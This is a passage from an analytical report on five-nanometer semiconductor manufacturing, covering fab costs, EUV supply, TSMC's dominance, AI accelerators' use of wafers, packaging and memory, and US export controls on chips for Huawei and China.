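Development costs work the same way. Suppose a process costs $3 billion to develop and stays in production for five years. Fab 18 at full capacity would make five million wafers in that time, so development would add $600 to the cost of each. According to SemiWiki, GlobalFoundries was trying to reach 12,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. At that rate it would make 720,000 wafers in five years, and development would add almost $4,200 to the cost of each.

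Estimates of how much more GlobalFoundries needed to spend on 7 nm vary. SemiWiki gives $3 billion, half of it borrowed, to reach 12,000 wafers a month. CDRinfo's *UMC and GLOBALFOUNDRIES Won't Develop 7nm Technology* gives $2 billion to $4 billion for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. The budget for TSMC's Fab 18 was about $200,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, which is equivalent to $2.4 billion for 12,000 wafers and $9 billion for 45,000. A 7 nm fab should cost less than that, and GlobalFoundries could have reused some of its equipment, but SemiWiki's figure fits TSMC's spending better.

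### One supplier of EUV machines

Only two companies, ASML and Japan's Nikon, sell lithography machines that can make chips at 90 nm or below at scale, according to Khan and Flynn. Only ASML sells EUV machines. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. Four equal suppliers would score 4 × 25² = 2,500, while leading-edge lithography, with a single supplier, scores the maximum of 100² = 10,000.

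A fab needs many EUV machines. Making a million N5 wafers a year, with 14 EUV layers each, requires 14 million exposures. One machine running nonstop at 175 wafers per hour would complete about 1.5 million exposures a year, so Fab 18 would need more than nine machines. No machine runs nonstop, and a higher dose slows it down. At half the nominal rate, the fab would need more than 18.

ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so a chipmaker that cannot buy from it has no alternative, and one that orders late has to wait. That makes ASML an obvious control point, but it does not explain why the other foundries gave up. GlobalFoundries had bought two machines and expected to resell them. At half the nominal rate, those two could have handled about 9,000 wafers a month on a process like N5, so it would have needed more to compete. But its problem was paying for and filling a larger fab, and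 a second supplier of EUV machines would have solved neither unless the machines were much cheaper.

### Experience, design tools and customers

A chipmaker with enough money and machines still has to learn how to run the process. Engineers find out which of the hundreds of steps cause defects by measuring finished wafers, changing a setting and trying again. With more wafers, they find rare defects sooner and can run more trials at once. TSMC could do much of this on small phone processors before AI companies ordered dies about nine times as large. A new foundry with only AI customers would have to learn on these large dies, which are the most likely to be ruined by defects.

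Some of this knowledge is hard to buy because it is spread across many people. Khan and Flynn note that TSMC, Samsung and Intel together have decades of experience and tens of thousands of employees with highly specialized skills. A company that falls behind can also face further delays. According to Wang, UMC's trouble at 130 nm delayed its move to 300 mm wafers by three years.

A foundry's process design kit and the libraries of ready-made cells and memory blocks that come with it tie a chip to that foundry. A layout drawn for N5 would break the design rules of Samsung's 5LPE, which require wires to be further apart. A designer who switches foundries can keep the abstract description of the logic but has to redo the physical layout, find new versions of the licensed blocks, check the timing again and pay for new masks.

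This work starts long before production. TSMC now plans with customers at least two to three years ahead, according to remarks from an earnings call reposted by SemiWiki. A rival that offers a better price today is therefore competing for chips that will ship years later. Designing every chip for two foundries would provide a backup, but would repeat a large part of the design cost.

A new plant also needs customers that order enough to fill it, and five-nanometer wafers suit only part of the market. Patton expected that about 75 percent of the chip market would still be at 12 nm or older nodes in 2022. Makers of phones and large processors were the main exceptions, and a foundry had to win at least one of them as a customer. By 2022 TSMC earned more than half its revenue from its 7 nm and 5 nm lines, according to Wong and Plummer, so the market was large enough to support one very profitable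 leader, but not necessarily several.

The barriers reinforce one another. Orders from large customers keep a fab full, which lowers the cost per wafer and helps engineers improve yields faster, and better yields attract more customers. A subsidy could pay for a building and its machines, but the new fab would still need orders from chip designers who already have a working supplier.

### Why TSMC put the node at one site

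TSMC planned all three phases of Fab 18 next to one another in Tainan rather than building three smaller five-nanometer fabs in different places. Engineers who fix a problem in one building can apply the solution next door, and the phases can share specialists, spare parts and supplies. SemiWiki estimates that a larger fab also saves several hundred dollars per wafer, even above 15,000 wafers a month.

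TSMC's own explanations are similar. When it chose Tainan for its 3 nm fab, TSMC (2017) cited its existing cluster there and a complete local supply chain, and it thanked the government for commitments on land, water and electricity. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company reserves land in Taiwan for the newest node because production has to work closely with research and development.

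He also said that TSMC has historically not added capacity to a node after reaching its target. This helps explain why a node tends to stay where it started. When demand for an older process exceeds expectations, the company is usually already spending its money on the next one. TSMC has been converting five-nanometer tools in Tainan to three-nanometer production, which is easier because both nodes are at the same site.

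One site per node is a preference, though, not a technical requirement. TSMC started its 2 nm process at two sites in Taiwan, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. One site can also count as more than one plant. Fab 18 had a single address but three separately built phases, so even the original five-nanometer plan can be counted as one plant or three.

### Why high demand did not bring more competitors

High prices normally attract new producers, but a new fab cannot sell anything for years. SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying on the April 2026 call that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, or three to five years from the start of construction to full production. Wei was answering questions that touched on Terafab, Elon Musk's proposed chip complex in Texas, so he had a commercial reason to make entry sound hard.

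TSMC's record supports him. The first phase of Fab 18 took about a year of construction before equipment could move in, and TSMC planned on roughly another year before volume production, which began in the second quarter of 2020, a little over two years after groundbreaking. The third phase was not due to start production until 2021. In Arizona, construction of TSMC's second fab was complete by April 2026, but the company did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027, more than a year later.

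These times assume that the process already exists. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes more than five years to develop the technology and product, prepare capacity and reach high volume, and five to seven years for A14, a process planned for 2028. A newcomer could aim for an older node, but would have to develop its own version or license one. One veteran analyst, cited in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026), expected Terafab to take five to ten years.

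A company that decides to build a fab during a shortage also risks finishing it after the shortage ends. Asked in January 2026 whether AI demand was real, even TSMC's Wei said he was "very nervous" about spending $52 billion to $56 billion that year, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter* reported. If AI orders decline, TSMC can fall back on other products and customers, which a new entrant with one expensive fab would lack.

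UMC's position shows how little the boom has changed this. TrendForce's *UMC Reportedly Mulls Rejoining Advanced Node Race via Rumored Intel 6nm Tie-Up* (2025) relayed a report that the company was considering 6 nm production, possibly with Intel's help. UMC has confirmed a more modest project with Intel to make 12 nm chips. It expects production to start in 2027, ten years after it stopped competing at the most advanced nodes, according to Focus Taiwan's *12nm program with Intel on schedule, production slated for 2027* (2026).

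### Why Samsung won few AI accelerators

Samsung overcame these barriers. It had the money, the EUV machines and a five-nanometer process in production in 2020, yet TSMC made the leading AI accelerators of the following years. The public evidence is weak for the usual explanation, which is poor yield at Samsung. TSMC published a defect density for N5, but the reports of low yields at Samsung came from analysts and unnamed people in the industry and included no comparable figure.

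If Samsung did have more defects, they would have reduced the yield of large AI dies more than that of phone chips. Doubling the defect density from 0.1 to 0.2 per square centimeter would lower the yield of an A14-sized phone processor from 92 to 84 percent, and the yield of an H100-sized die from 44 to 20 percent. With faulty blocks switched off, as in the earlier example, the saleable share of H100-sized dies would fall from 78 to 61 percent. So a gap in yield that a phone company could accept might have put off an AI company, but nobody outside Samsung and its customers can say how large the gap was.

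Qualcomm used Samsung's 4 nm process for its top phone processor in late 2021, then moved an updated version to TSMC in mid-2022. Low yields at Samsung could explain the move, but so could the lower power consumption of chips made by TSMC.

Samsung's larger memory cells and the late arrival of 4LPE put it at a disadvantage regardless of its yields. TSMC could also package the finished dies with HBM. Akimitsu estimates that a single company does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that current AI accelerators need, so choosing Samsung for the logic die could have meant splitting the work between two competing manufacturers.

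Market commentators often add that Samsung competes with its own customers. The analyst G. Dan Hutcheson told IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that TSMC was in a "very unique position" because, unlike Samsung and Intel, it did not. This is a good reason for a phone maker such as Apple to avoid Samsung, but a weaker one for NVIDIA, which doesn't sell phones. For NVIDIA, the argument applies more to Intel, which sells its own data-center processors.

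## 2022 to 2025: AI chips move to the five-nanometer node

NVIDIA made the A100, its leading accelerator from 2020 to 2022, on TSMC's 7 nm process. Its successor, the H100, was NVIDIA's first five-nanometer-class AI chip. It was shipping by October 2022, according to Epoch AI, about two years after the first N5 phone chips went on sale. The other large designers followed over the next two years, all using TSMC.

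| Accelerator family | Process for the computing dies | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | 4N | Late 2022 |
| AMD MI300 (MI300A, MI300X, MI325X) | 5 nm | Late 2023 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 5 nm | 2024 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5 nm | Late 2024 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200, B300) | 4NP | Late 2024 |
| AMD MI350 (MI350X, MI355X) | 3 nm | Mid-2025 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3 nm | Second half of 2025 |
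| Amazon Trainium3 | 3 nm | December 2025 |

NVIDIA's move took several quarters. In early 2023 it still sold more 7 nm accelerators (about 88,000) than Hopper chips (about 64,000). In the second quarter it sold about 183,000 Hopper chips and 91,000 of the 7 nm accelerators. Google tends to switch a production line from one TPU to the next with little overlap, and it replaced the v5e with the v6e around the end of 2024.

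NVIDIA kept Blackwell in the five-nanometer class rather than wait for a denser process, and put two dies of about 800 square millimeters each in one package. Each die is nearly as large as the H100's single die. The B200 is rated for about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, or 1.26 times as many per die, so most of the gain came from using twice as much silicon.

### What share of AI chips used the node

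Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also measures sales in H100-equivalents, because a simple count gives a small TPU the same weight as a B200. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Real performance can differ from the peak, but the measure gives a rough idea of how much computing power each node supplied.

Most companies don't publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them. For NVIDIA, it splits the revenue from AI computing hardware among chip types and divides each share by that chip's estimated price. For Google, it estimates what the company paid Broadcom for TPUs and divides that by a price estimated from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin.

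Epoch AI's sales table of January 2026 is complete up to September 2025. For the first nine months of that year it gives these totals:

| Chips | Node | Units | Share of units | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 5 nm class | 2.06 million | 27% | 54% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5 nm class | 1.79 million | 23% | 17% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 5 nm class | 1.43 million | 19% | 10% |
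| NVIDIA Hopper | 5 nm class | 1.22 million | 16% | 8% |
| AMD MI300 family | 5 nm class | 0.26 million | 3% | 4% |
| Huawei Ascend | 7 nm class | 0.60 million | 8% | 4% |
| Google TPU v5 | not assigned here | 0.22 million | 3% | 1% |
| TPU v7 and AMD MI350 | 3 nm | 0.10 million | 1% | 3% |

In 2025, five-nanometer-class chips made up 88 percent of AI chips by unit count and 93 percent by computing power.

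This is less clearly true of earlier years. In 2023, Hopper chips accounted for 78 percent of the computing power that NVIDIA and Google added, but only 44 percent of the units. In 2024, when the data also cover Amazon, AMD and Huawei, the five-nanometer share was 83 percent of computing power and 59 percent of units. These are low estimates because they leave out Google's TPU v5 chips, which may also belong to the five-nanometer class. Over the whole period from 2022 to September 2025, the class made up about two thirds of the units and 87 percent of the computing power.

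Epoch AI had assumed 2.5 million Amazon Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but in February 2026 Amazon reported 1.4 million. With Epoch AI's revised quarterly figures, the five-nanometer share for 2025 falls only slightly, to 87 percent of units and 92 percent of computing power.

NVIDIA's figures are better established. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. If Huang's Blackwell figure is right, the five-nanometer share was a little higher than the table shows.

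Epoch AI thinks the designers it doesn't track, such as Meta and Microsoft, probably hold less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. Even if they had supplied 10 percent of the total in 2025, all of it from chips outside the five-nanometer class, that class would still have accounted for about 83 percent.

The five-nanometer class's share can only be estimated roughly for the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts NVIDIA's share at 65.5 percent of the computing power shipped that quarter by the companies it includes. NVIDIA was selling only Hopper and Blackwell accelerators by then, so the five-nanometer class had about two thirds of the total even if every Google, Amazon and AMD chip was already on 3 nm. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the B300 alone had come to supply most of the computing power NVIDIA sold.

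### Estimating how many wafers TSMC makes

To find out how much of the node's output AI chips used, one needs to know how many wafers TSMC made. The company doesn't publish wafer counts by node, but it does publish each node's share of wafer revenue. Epoch AI divides this revenue by an estimated price per wafer. For the fourth quarter of 2025, with a price of $17,500, the calculation for the N5 family is

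$10.08 billion / $17,500 = 576,000 wafers

The same method gives these figures for the other quarters:

| Quarter | 5 nm revenue | 5 nm wafers | 3 nm wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $6.07 billion | 347,000 | 72,000 |
| Q2 2024 | $6.48 billion | 370,000 | 139,000 |
| Q3 2024 | $6.35 billion | 363,000 | 201,000 |
| Q4 2024 | $7.92 billion | 453,000 | 300,000 |
| Q1 2025 | $7.74 billion | 442,000 | 244,000 |
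| Q2 2025 | $9.33 billion | 533,000 | 302,000 |
| Q3 2025 | $10.81 billion | 617,000 | 332,000 |
| Q4 2025 | $10.08 billion | 576,000 | 400,000 |

The five-nanometer total for 2025 is about 2.2 million wafers, more than twice the one million a year that TSMC had planned for the first three phases of Fab 18.

The wafer price is a weak point in the estimate because TSMC negotiates prices privately and they vary by customer, volume and process variant. Epoch AI uses a range of $16,000 to $19,000 for 5 nm, which puts output in the fourth quarter of 2025 between 531,000 and 630,000 wafers. As a check, it compared its 3 nm figures for 2025 with those of the research firm SemiAnalysis and found its own 4 to 13 percent higher, depending on the quarter. The comparison suggests the method works reasonably well, but it doesn't test the 5 nm price.

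To include Samsung and others, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 90 percent of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below, with a range of 85 to 95 percent. This raises the fourth-quarter figure to 640,000 wafers worldwide. The 90 percent estimate comes from analysts who may have also counted 7 nm capacity.

### How many wafers a million accelerators need

On the demand side, Epoch AI converts accelerators into wafers with a formula that allows for defective dies and failed packages:

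wafers = accelerators / (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

The H100 and H200 are the simplest case. Both contain the same single logic die, as the think tank IFP notes, and differ in their memory. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer divides the wafer's area by the die's area and subtracts a term for the partial dies at the edge. For an 814 square millimeter die on a 300 mm wafer, it gives

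π × 150² / 814 − π × 300 / √(2 × 814) ≈ 63

Suppose that 60 percent of the dies work and 97 percent of the packages succeed. One million accelerators then need

1,000,000 / (63 × 0.60 × 0.97) ≈ 27,300 wafers

This is 4.7 percent of TSMC's five-nanometer output in the fourth quarter of 2025. Epoch AI also leaves out a 3 mm margin at the edge of the wafer, which would lower the count to about 60 dies per wafer and raise the requirement to about 28,600 wafers.

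The result depends much more on die yield. The million accelerators would need about 37,000 wafers at the 44 percent yield calculated earlier, which assumes that any defect ruins a die, but about 21,000 at the 78 percent yield for dies with faulty blocks switched off. NVIDIA and TSMC don't publish the true figure.

A Blackwell chip needs two working dies in one package, so a wafer's 63 candidate dies are enough for only 31.5 chips before any losses. Manufacturers test the dies before packaging and use only the good ones, so the die yield doesn't have to be squared. With the same yields as before, a million Blackwell chips need 54,500 wafers, or 9.5 percent of the quarter's output.

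Packaging losses are probably higher for Blackwell, because its CoWoS-L packaging is newer and more complex. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200 uses a packaging yield of 65 to 95 percent. A million chips would then need 56,000 to 81,000 wafers, still assuming a die yield of 60 percent.

Blackwell still provides more computing power per wafer than Hopper if its yields are good. At equal yields, a Blackwell chip uses twice as much of a wafer as a Hopper chip but has 2.5 times the computing power, a gain of about 26 percent per wafer. At a packaging yield of 65 percent, the advantage would disappear.

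AMD divided the MI300X's computing circuits among eight dies totaling about 920 square millimeters. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 89 percent of these dies would be free of defects. With a packaging yield of 97 percent, a million MI300X chips would need only about 17,000 five-nanometer wafers. But the eight dies sit on top of four larger 6 nm dies, so AMD also needs wafers from an older node and more complicated packaging.

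Sales figures leave out accelerators that were made but never sold. In April 2025 the United States restricted exports of the H20, a reduced version of Hopper for the Chinese market, and NVIDIA wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. At the estimated production cost, that inventory represents 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which would have taken about 18,000 wafers at the yields in the first example. Epoch AI includes such chips in its estimate of demand.

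### Few of the wafers, most of the packaging and memory

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a dataset from April 2026 that applies these methods to NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. The dataset compares their use of logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM with total supply. For packaging, it interpolates supply between analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity at the end of each year. For memory, it divides a manufacturer's HBM revenue by that company's estimated market share, then checks the result against published figures for the whole market.

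| Component | Four designers, 2025 | NVIDIA alone, 2024 | NVIDIA alone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nm | about 10% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| CoWoS packaging | about 87% | 53.4% | 58.5% |
| HBM, by value | about 90% | 45.6% | 69.3% |

AI designers thus used most of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about a tenth of the advanced logic wafers. They could have obtained more wafers by outbidding other customers, but not much more CoWoS packaging or HBM, because there were few other customers to outbid for those.

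They could also have afforded it. If 60 percent of dies and 85 percent of packages worked, one wafer would make about 16 B200s. Huang said in 2024 that the chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, so those 16 would sell for roughly $500,000 to $650,000, compared with about $17,000 for the wafer. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $52.1 billion on components in 2025, including $7.0 billion on logic wafers and $31.5 billion on HBM.

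The scarcest component shifted from CoWoS packaging to HBM during 2025. The four designers used 98 to 99 percent of CoWoS capacity in the winter of 2024 to 2025. TSMC then expanded that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later, and their share fell to between 83 and 86 percent. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025. NVIDIA needed much more memory per chip, because the B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 on the H100. US export restrictions from December 2024 also reduced Chinese purchases of HBM, which left more for American designers.

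### Why Epoch AI gives both 10 and 12 percent

In a shorter analysis, Epoch AI puts the four designers' share of advanced logic at about 12 percent and their shares of CoWoS and HBM at over 90 percent. Much of the difference in the logic figures arises because the shorter analysis assumes that the fab makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, while the longer methodology assumes 10 weeks.

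With the 16-week lag, chips shipped in 2025 drew on wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. Epoch AI approximates this supply as one third of 2024's production plus two thirds of 2025's. The quarterly estimates, scaled up to the whole world, give about 2.5 million wafers for 2024 and 3.8 million for 2025 at 3 and 5 nm combined, so the supply for the shifted year is

2.5 / 3 + 3.8 × 2 / 3 ≈ 3.4 million wafers

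If demand was 10 percent of 3.8 million wafers, it was about 11 percent of 3.4 million. The two analyses also treat inventory differently. The shorter one assumes that half of NVIDIA's and AMD's unfinished chips had already reached packaging, while the longer one assumes 70 percent for NVIDIA and leaves out AMD's unfinished chips to avoid counting them twice. Rounding could account for some of the remaining difference.

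The lag is uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a third figure for it, 12 weeks, in its FAQ. The uncertainty affects quarterly shares more than annual ones. Shares for the last quarter of 2025 are especially uncertain because many of the chips then in production shipped in 2026, so Epoch AI had to infer their number from NVIDIA's inventory and projections for Google and Amazon.

Outside estimates support the packaging and memory figures. JP Morgan put NVIDIA's CoWoS use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. TrendForce put NVIDIA's share of HBM in 2025 at 68 percent, compared with Epoch AI's 69 percent. The estimates for Google agree less closely. JP Morgan's 2025 figure for Broadcom is 96,000 CoWoS wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google, but Broadcom also makes AI chips for other customers.

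Epoch AI cites no independent estimate of AI's share of logic wafers. Its own estimate may well be off by a few percentage points, since it depends on unpublished prices, yields and sales. But the logic share would come close to the packaging and memory shares only if the estimate were too low by a factor of eight or nine, and none of the known uncertainties is that large.

### Who used the other wafers

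Epoch AI doesn't break down the remaining 90 percent. It mentions Apple and Qualcomm as buyers, and the remainder also includes AI designers it doesn't track, other kinds of chips from NVIDIA and AMD, and any error in the model. Unused factory capacity should be a small part, because the estimate of logic wafer supply is based on TSMC's sales.

Phone processors are small, but phone makers need many of them. About 730 dies the size of Apple's A14 fit on a wafer, and at a 92 percent yield about 670 of them work. Making 200 million of these processors would therefore take about 300,000 wafers, enough for 11 million H100s at the yields in the earlier example.

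Epoch AI says that Apple probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined. That comparison is little help in judging AI's use of the five-nanometer lines, because hardly any AI chips had moved to 3 nm by 2025. The 10 percent figure has a similar problem because it combines both nodes. At $17,500 each, the $7.0 billion that the four designers spent on logic would have bought 400,000 wafers. If nearly all of those were five-nanometer wafers, AI chips used about 17 percent of the 2.4 million five-nanometer wafers that Epoch AI estimates were made worldwide in 2025.

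Even then, about five-sixths of five-nanometer wafers went to other products, so knowing a plant's wafer output would not be enough to work out how many AI chips it had made.

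## 2020 to 2026: export controls reach the foundry

Most five-nanometer wafers go into products other than AI chips, so a government that restricted all of them to cut off a rival's AI chips would disrupt a much larger trade. To avoid that, it has to control which chips a plant makes and for whom. The United States has tried to do this since 2020, although the main plant is in Taiwan and belongs to a Taiwanese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, grants licenses and fines companies that break them.

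### How US law reaches a plant in Taiwan

Export controls normally cover goods that leave a country or contain parts from it. A wafer processed in Tainan may do neither. BIS reaches it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that companies make abroad using US technology. For a chip, the rule works like this:

1. The plant contains equipment that is a "direct product" of US technology or software. The equipment itself may come from another country.
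2. That equipment is a "major component" of the plant, which means that the plant needs it to make the chip.
3. If the chip also meets the rule's conditions on its type, buyer or destination, it falls under the US Export Administration Regulations.
4. The foundry then needs a license from BIS to ship it, unless an exception applies.

Every advanced fab meets the first two conditions. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) argues that making advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools. American firms such as Applied Materials supply much of the deposition and etching equipment, and a foundry would have to replace all of it to escape the rule.

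The same test applies outside Taiwan. In June 2026 BIS fined Bosch about $36 million over sensors and automotive software from two of its German subsidiaries. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the plants used equipment that was a direct product of US technology, and Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates were end users.

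### Huawei loses N5

In May 2019, BIS added Huawei to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a license to receive US-controlled goods. TSMC could still make Huawei's chips, because most of them fell outside US jurisdiction. BIS closed this gap in May 2020 by amending the direct product rule (Federal Register, *Export Administration Regulations*, 2020). According to *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the amendment covered products that a listed Huawei company had designed or produced, if they came from a plant that depended on specified US technology.

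Huawei's Kirin 9000 was such a product. The rule gave foundries 120 days to ship wafers already in production, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. N5 had entered volume production only in the second quarter, so Huawei lost access to it within about half a year.

Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed until August, when BIS removed that option with its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the rule applied if Huawei took part in the transaction in any role or if the supplier knew that the item would go into a product for Huawei. The rule also covered wafers "whether finished or unfinished", as Covington (2020) pointed out, so a foundry could not avoid it by shipping partly processed wafers for someone else to complete.

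Taiwan has supported the restrictions, according to Heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. In June 2025 its government added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its own list of buyers to which Taiwanese companies cannot export strategic goods without a permit.

The Huawei rules depend on who the buyer is. Other Chinese companies could still order five-nanometer chips after 2020, including AI chips.

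### Limits on chips and equipment

On October 7, 2022, BIS began to control AI chips by their performance. A company needed a license to send China any chip that reached both of two thresholds, and the direct product rule extended this requirement to chips from foreign plants. The first threshold was 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

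NVIDIA's A100 reached both the performance and transfer-rate limits. NVIDIA then made versions for China with a slower connection, including the H800, which kept the H100's full computing speed. BIS concluded that such chips were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models, and it tightened the limits from November 17, 2023 (BIS 2023). The new test dropped the transfer rate and added performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the logic die in square millimeters. Without a density limit, a designer could have split a powerful processor into several smaller ones and sold them separately.

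| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Needed a license for China under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H100, H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

Designers can keep a chip just below such limits, as the H20 shows. The 2023 rule has a lower tier that covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is just below 2,400 and its density is below 3.2, so it meets neither condition. It uses the same large five-nanometer die as the H100, with much of its computing capability switched off.

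In October 2023, BIS also added two Chinese AI chip developers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, for a total of 13 entities. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, foundries need a license to deliver the chips they make for these companies.

The 2022 rule also required a license to send equipment to Chinese fabs that make "advanced-node" chips, and barred American engineers and companies from helping those fabs without one. For logic chips, an advanced node is 16/14 nm or below, or any process with non-planar transistors, such as FinFETs. The second test is useful because an inspector can check for fins with an electron microscope, whereas companies choose their own node names.

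BIS first defined advanced memory chips by a label, a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. In December 2024 it replaced the label with measurements from the industry's roadmap, a cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. It then found that real "18 nm" memory chips were less dense than the roadmap implied, so the definition missed some chips it was meant to cover. Six weeks after the December rule, it changed the limits to 0.0026 square micrometers and 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter.

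BIS's December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*, is better known for its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China could no longer freely buy HBM, even if it had the logic dies. This limited the same finished product in a second way, through memory plants in South Korea and elsewhere instead of a logic fab in Taiwan. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the rule also gave exporters eight new "red flags", warning signs they must resolve before shipping.

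In January 2025 BIS added to its export controls parts and software that improve a DUV machine's resolution or its overlay, which is how accurately it aligns one exposure with the last. This affects fabs that try to make dense chips without EUV, because they rely on multi-patterning, where each misaligned exposure distorts the finished layer.

### The dies in Huawei's accelerators

In the autumn of 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian chip-analysis firm, took apart an Ascend 910B, Huawei's leading AI processor at the time, from a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card. It found a logic die that TSMC had made on its 7 nm process, although TSMC had said four years earlier that it had stopped supplying Huawei.

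The die matched one that TSMC made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design in recent years and that they probably ended up with Huawei (Reuters investigation, carried in Claims Journal as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei.

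Three million dies would be a large supply for China, enough for up to 1.5 million of Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, which combines two dies in one package. Epoch AI's sales table lists about 600,000 Ascend chips for the first nine months of 2025. Stopping a foundry's shipments does not affect the dies a customer has already stored. A year after the discovery, TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in several 910C samples, along with older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

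TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending customers in China chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. Sophgo joined Huawei on the Entity List in January 2025, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security added 14 entities in China and two in Singapore.

The possible fine for TSMC is much larger. Reuters reported in April 2025 that it could reach $1 billion or more, because the law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions. That implies orders worth at least $500 million, or about $170 for each of three million dies. The price per die is plausible, because a five-nanometer wafer that costs $17,500 and has room for 63 large dies works out to about $278 per die, and seven-nanometer wafers are cheaper.

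TSMC received no billion-dollar fine in the next ten months. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed equipment shipments, which Miller & Chevalier called the second-highest penalty in BIS's history. The highest was the $300 million that the hard-drive maker Seagate paid in 2023 for supplying Huawei, so Applied Materials would have ranked third if TSMC had been fined $1 billion.

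### How much TSMC could have known

TSMC may have broken US law in two ways by filling Sophgo's orders. Chips for Huawei had needed a license since 2020, but TSMC might not have known the chips were for Huawei if Sophgo hid the real buyer. The performance limits of 2022 and 2023 applied even if Huawei was not involved, because Sophgo was itself a Chinese company. Heim criticized TSMC on this second point, arguing that the design was for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company based in China, especially when Huawei might end up with it.

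BIS later gave several reasons why a foundry might not recognise a controlled chip. The foundry's contract may prohibit it from analysing the customer's design file, and even with the file it may struggle to work out the chip's performance. The customer may also take the wafers elsewhere for packaging. Until 2025 the main warning sign for foundries was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. A customer could order dies with 49 billion transistors each and have another company put two of them in one package, for a total of 98 billion.

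These difficulties only partly excuse a foundry. TSMC knew the die's size, the process and the customer's country, and a very large die from a Chinese AI chip company was reason enough to ask for more information. It could not easily know who would use the finished product, and ownership records may not reveal that either. In September 2025 BIS extended its lists to cover companies at least 50 percent owned by listed entities, but a front company can buy for Huawei without belonging to it. During trade negotiations with China, BIS suspended this "Affiliates Rule" until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

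### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded to the Sophgo case in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, which reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packager that exports a logic chip at 16/14 nm or below, or one with non-planar transistors, must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip for data centers. Unless the exporter can overcome that presumption, it needs a license wherever such chips need one. The rule covers every five-nanometer logic chip, including phone processors.

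The rule gave three ways to avoid its restrictions, one of which depended on who designed the chip. It allowed a foundry to accept an approved designer's own statements about a chip's performance. BIS published an initial list of 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon. Designers headquartered in Taiwan or in countries that the United States trusts on export controls could also count as "authorized" without being on the list, if they had no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

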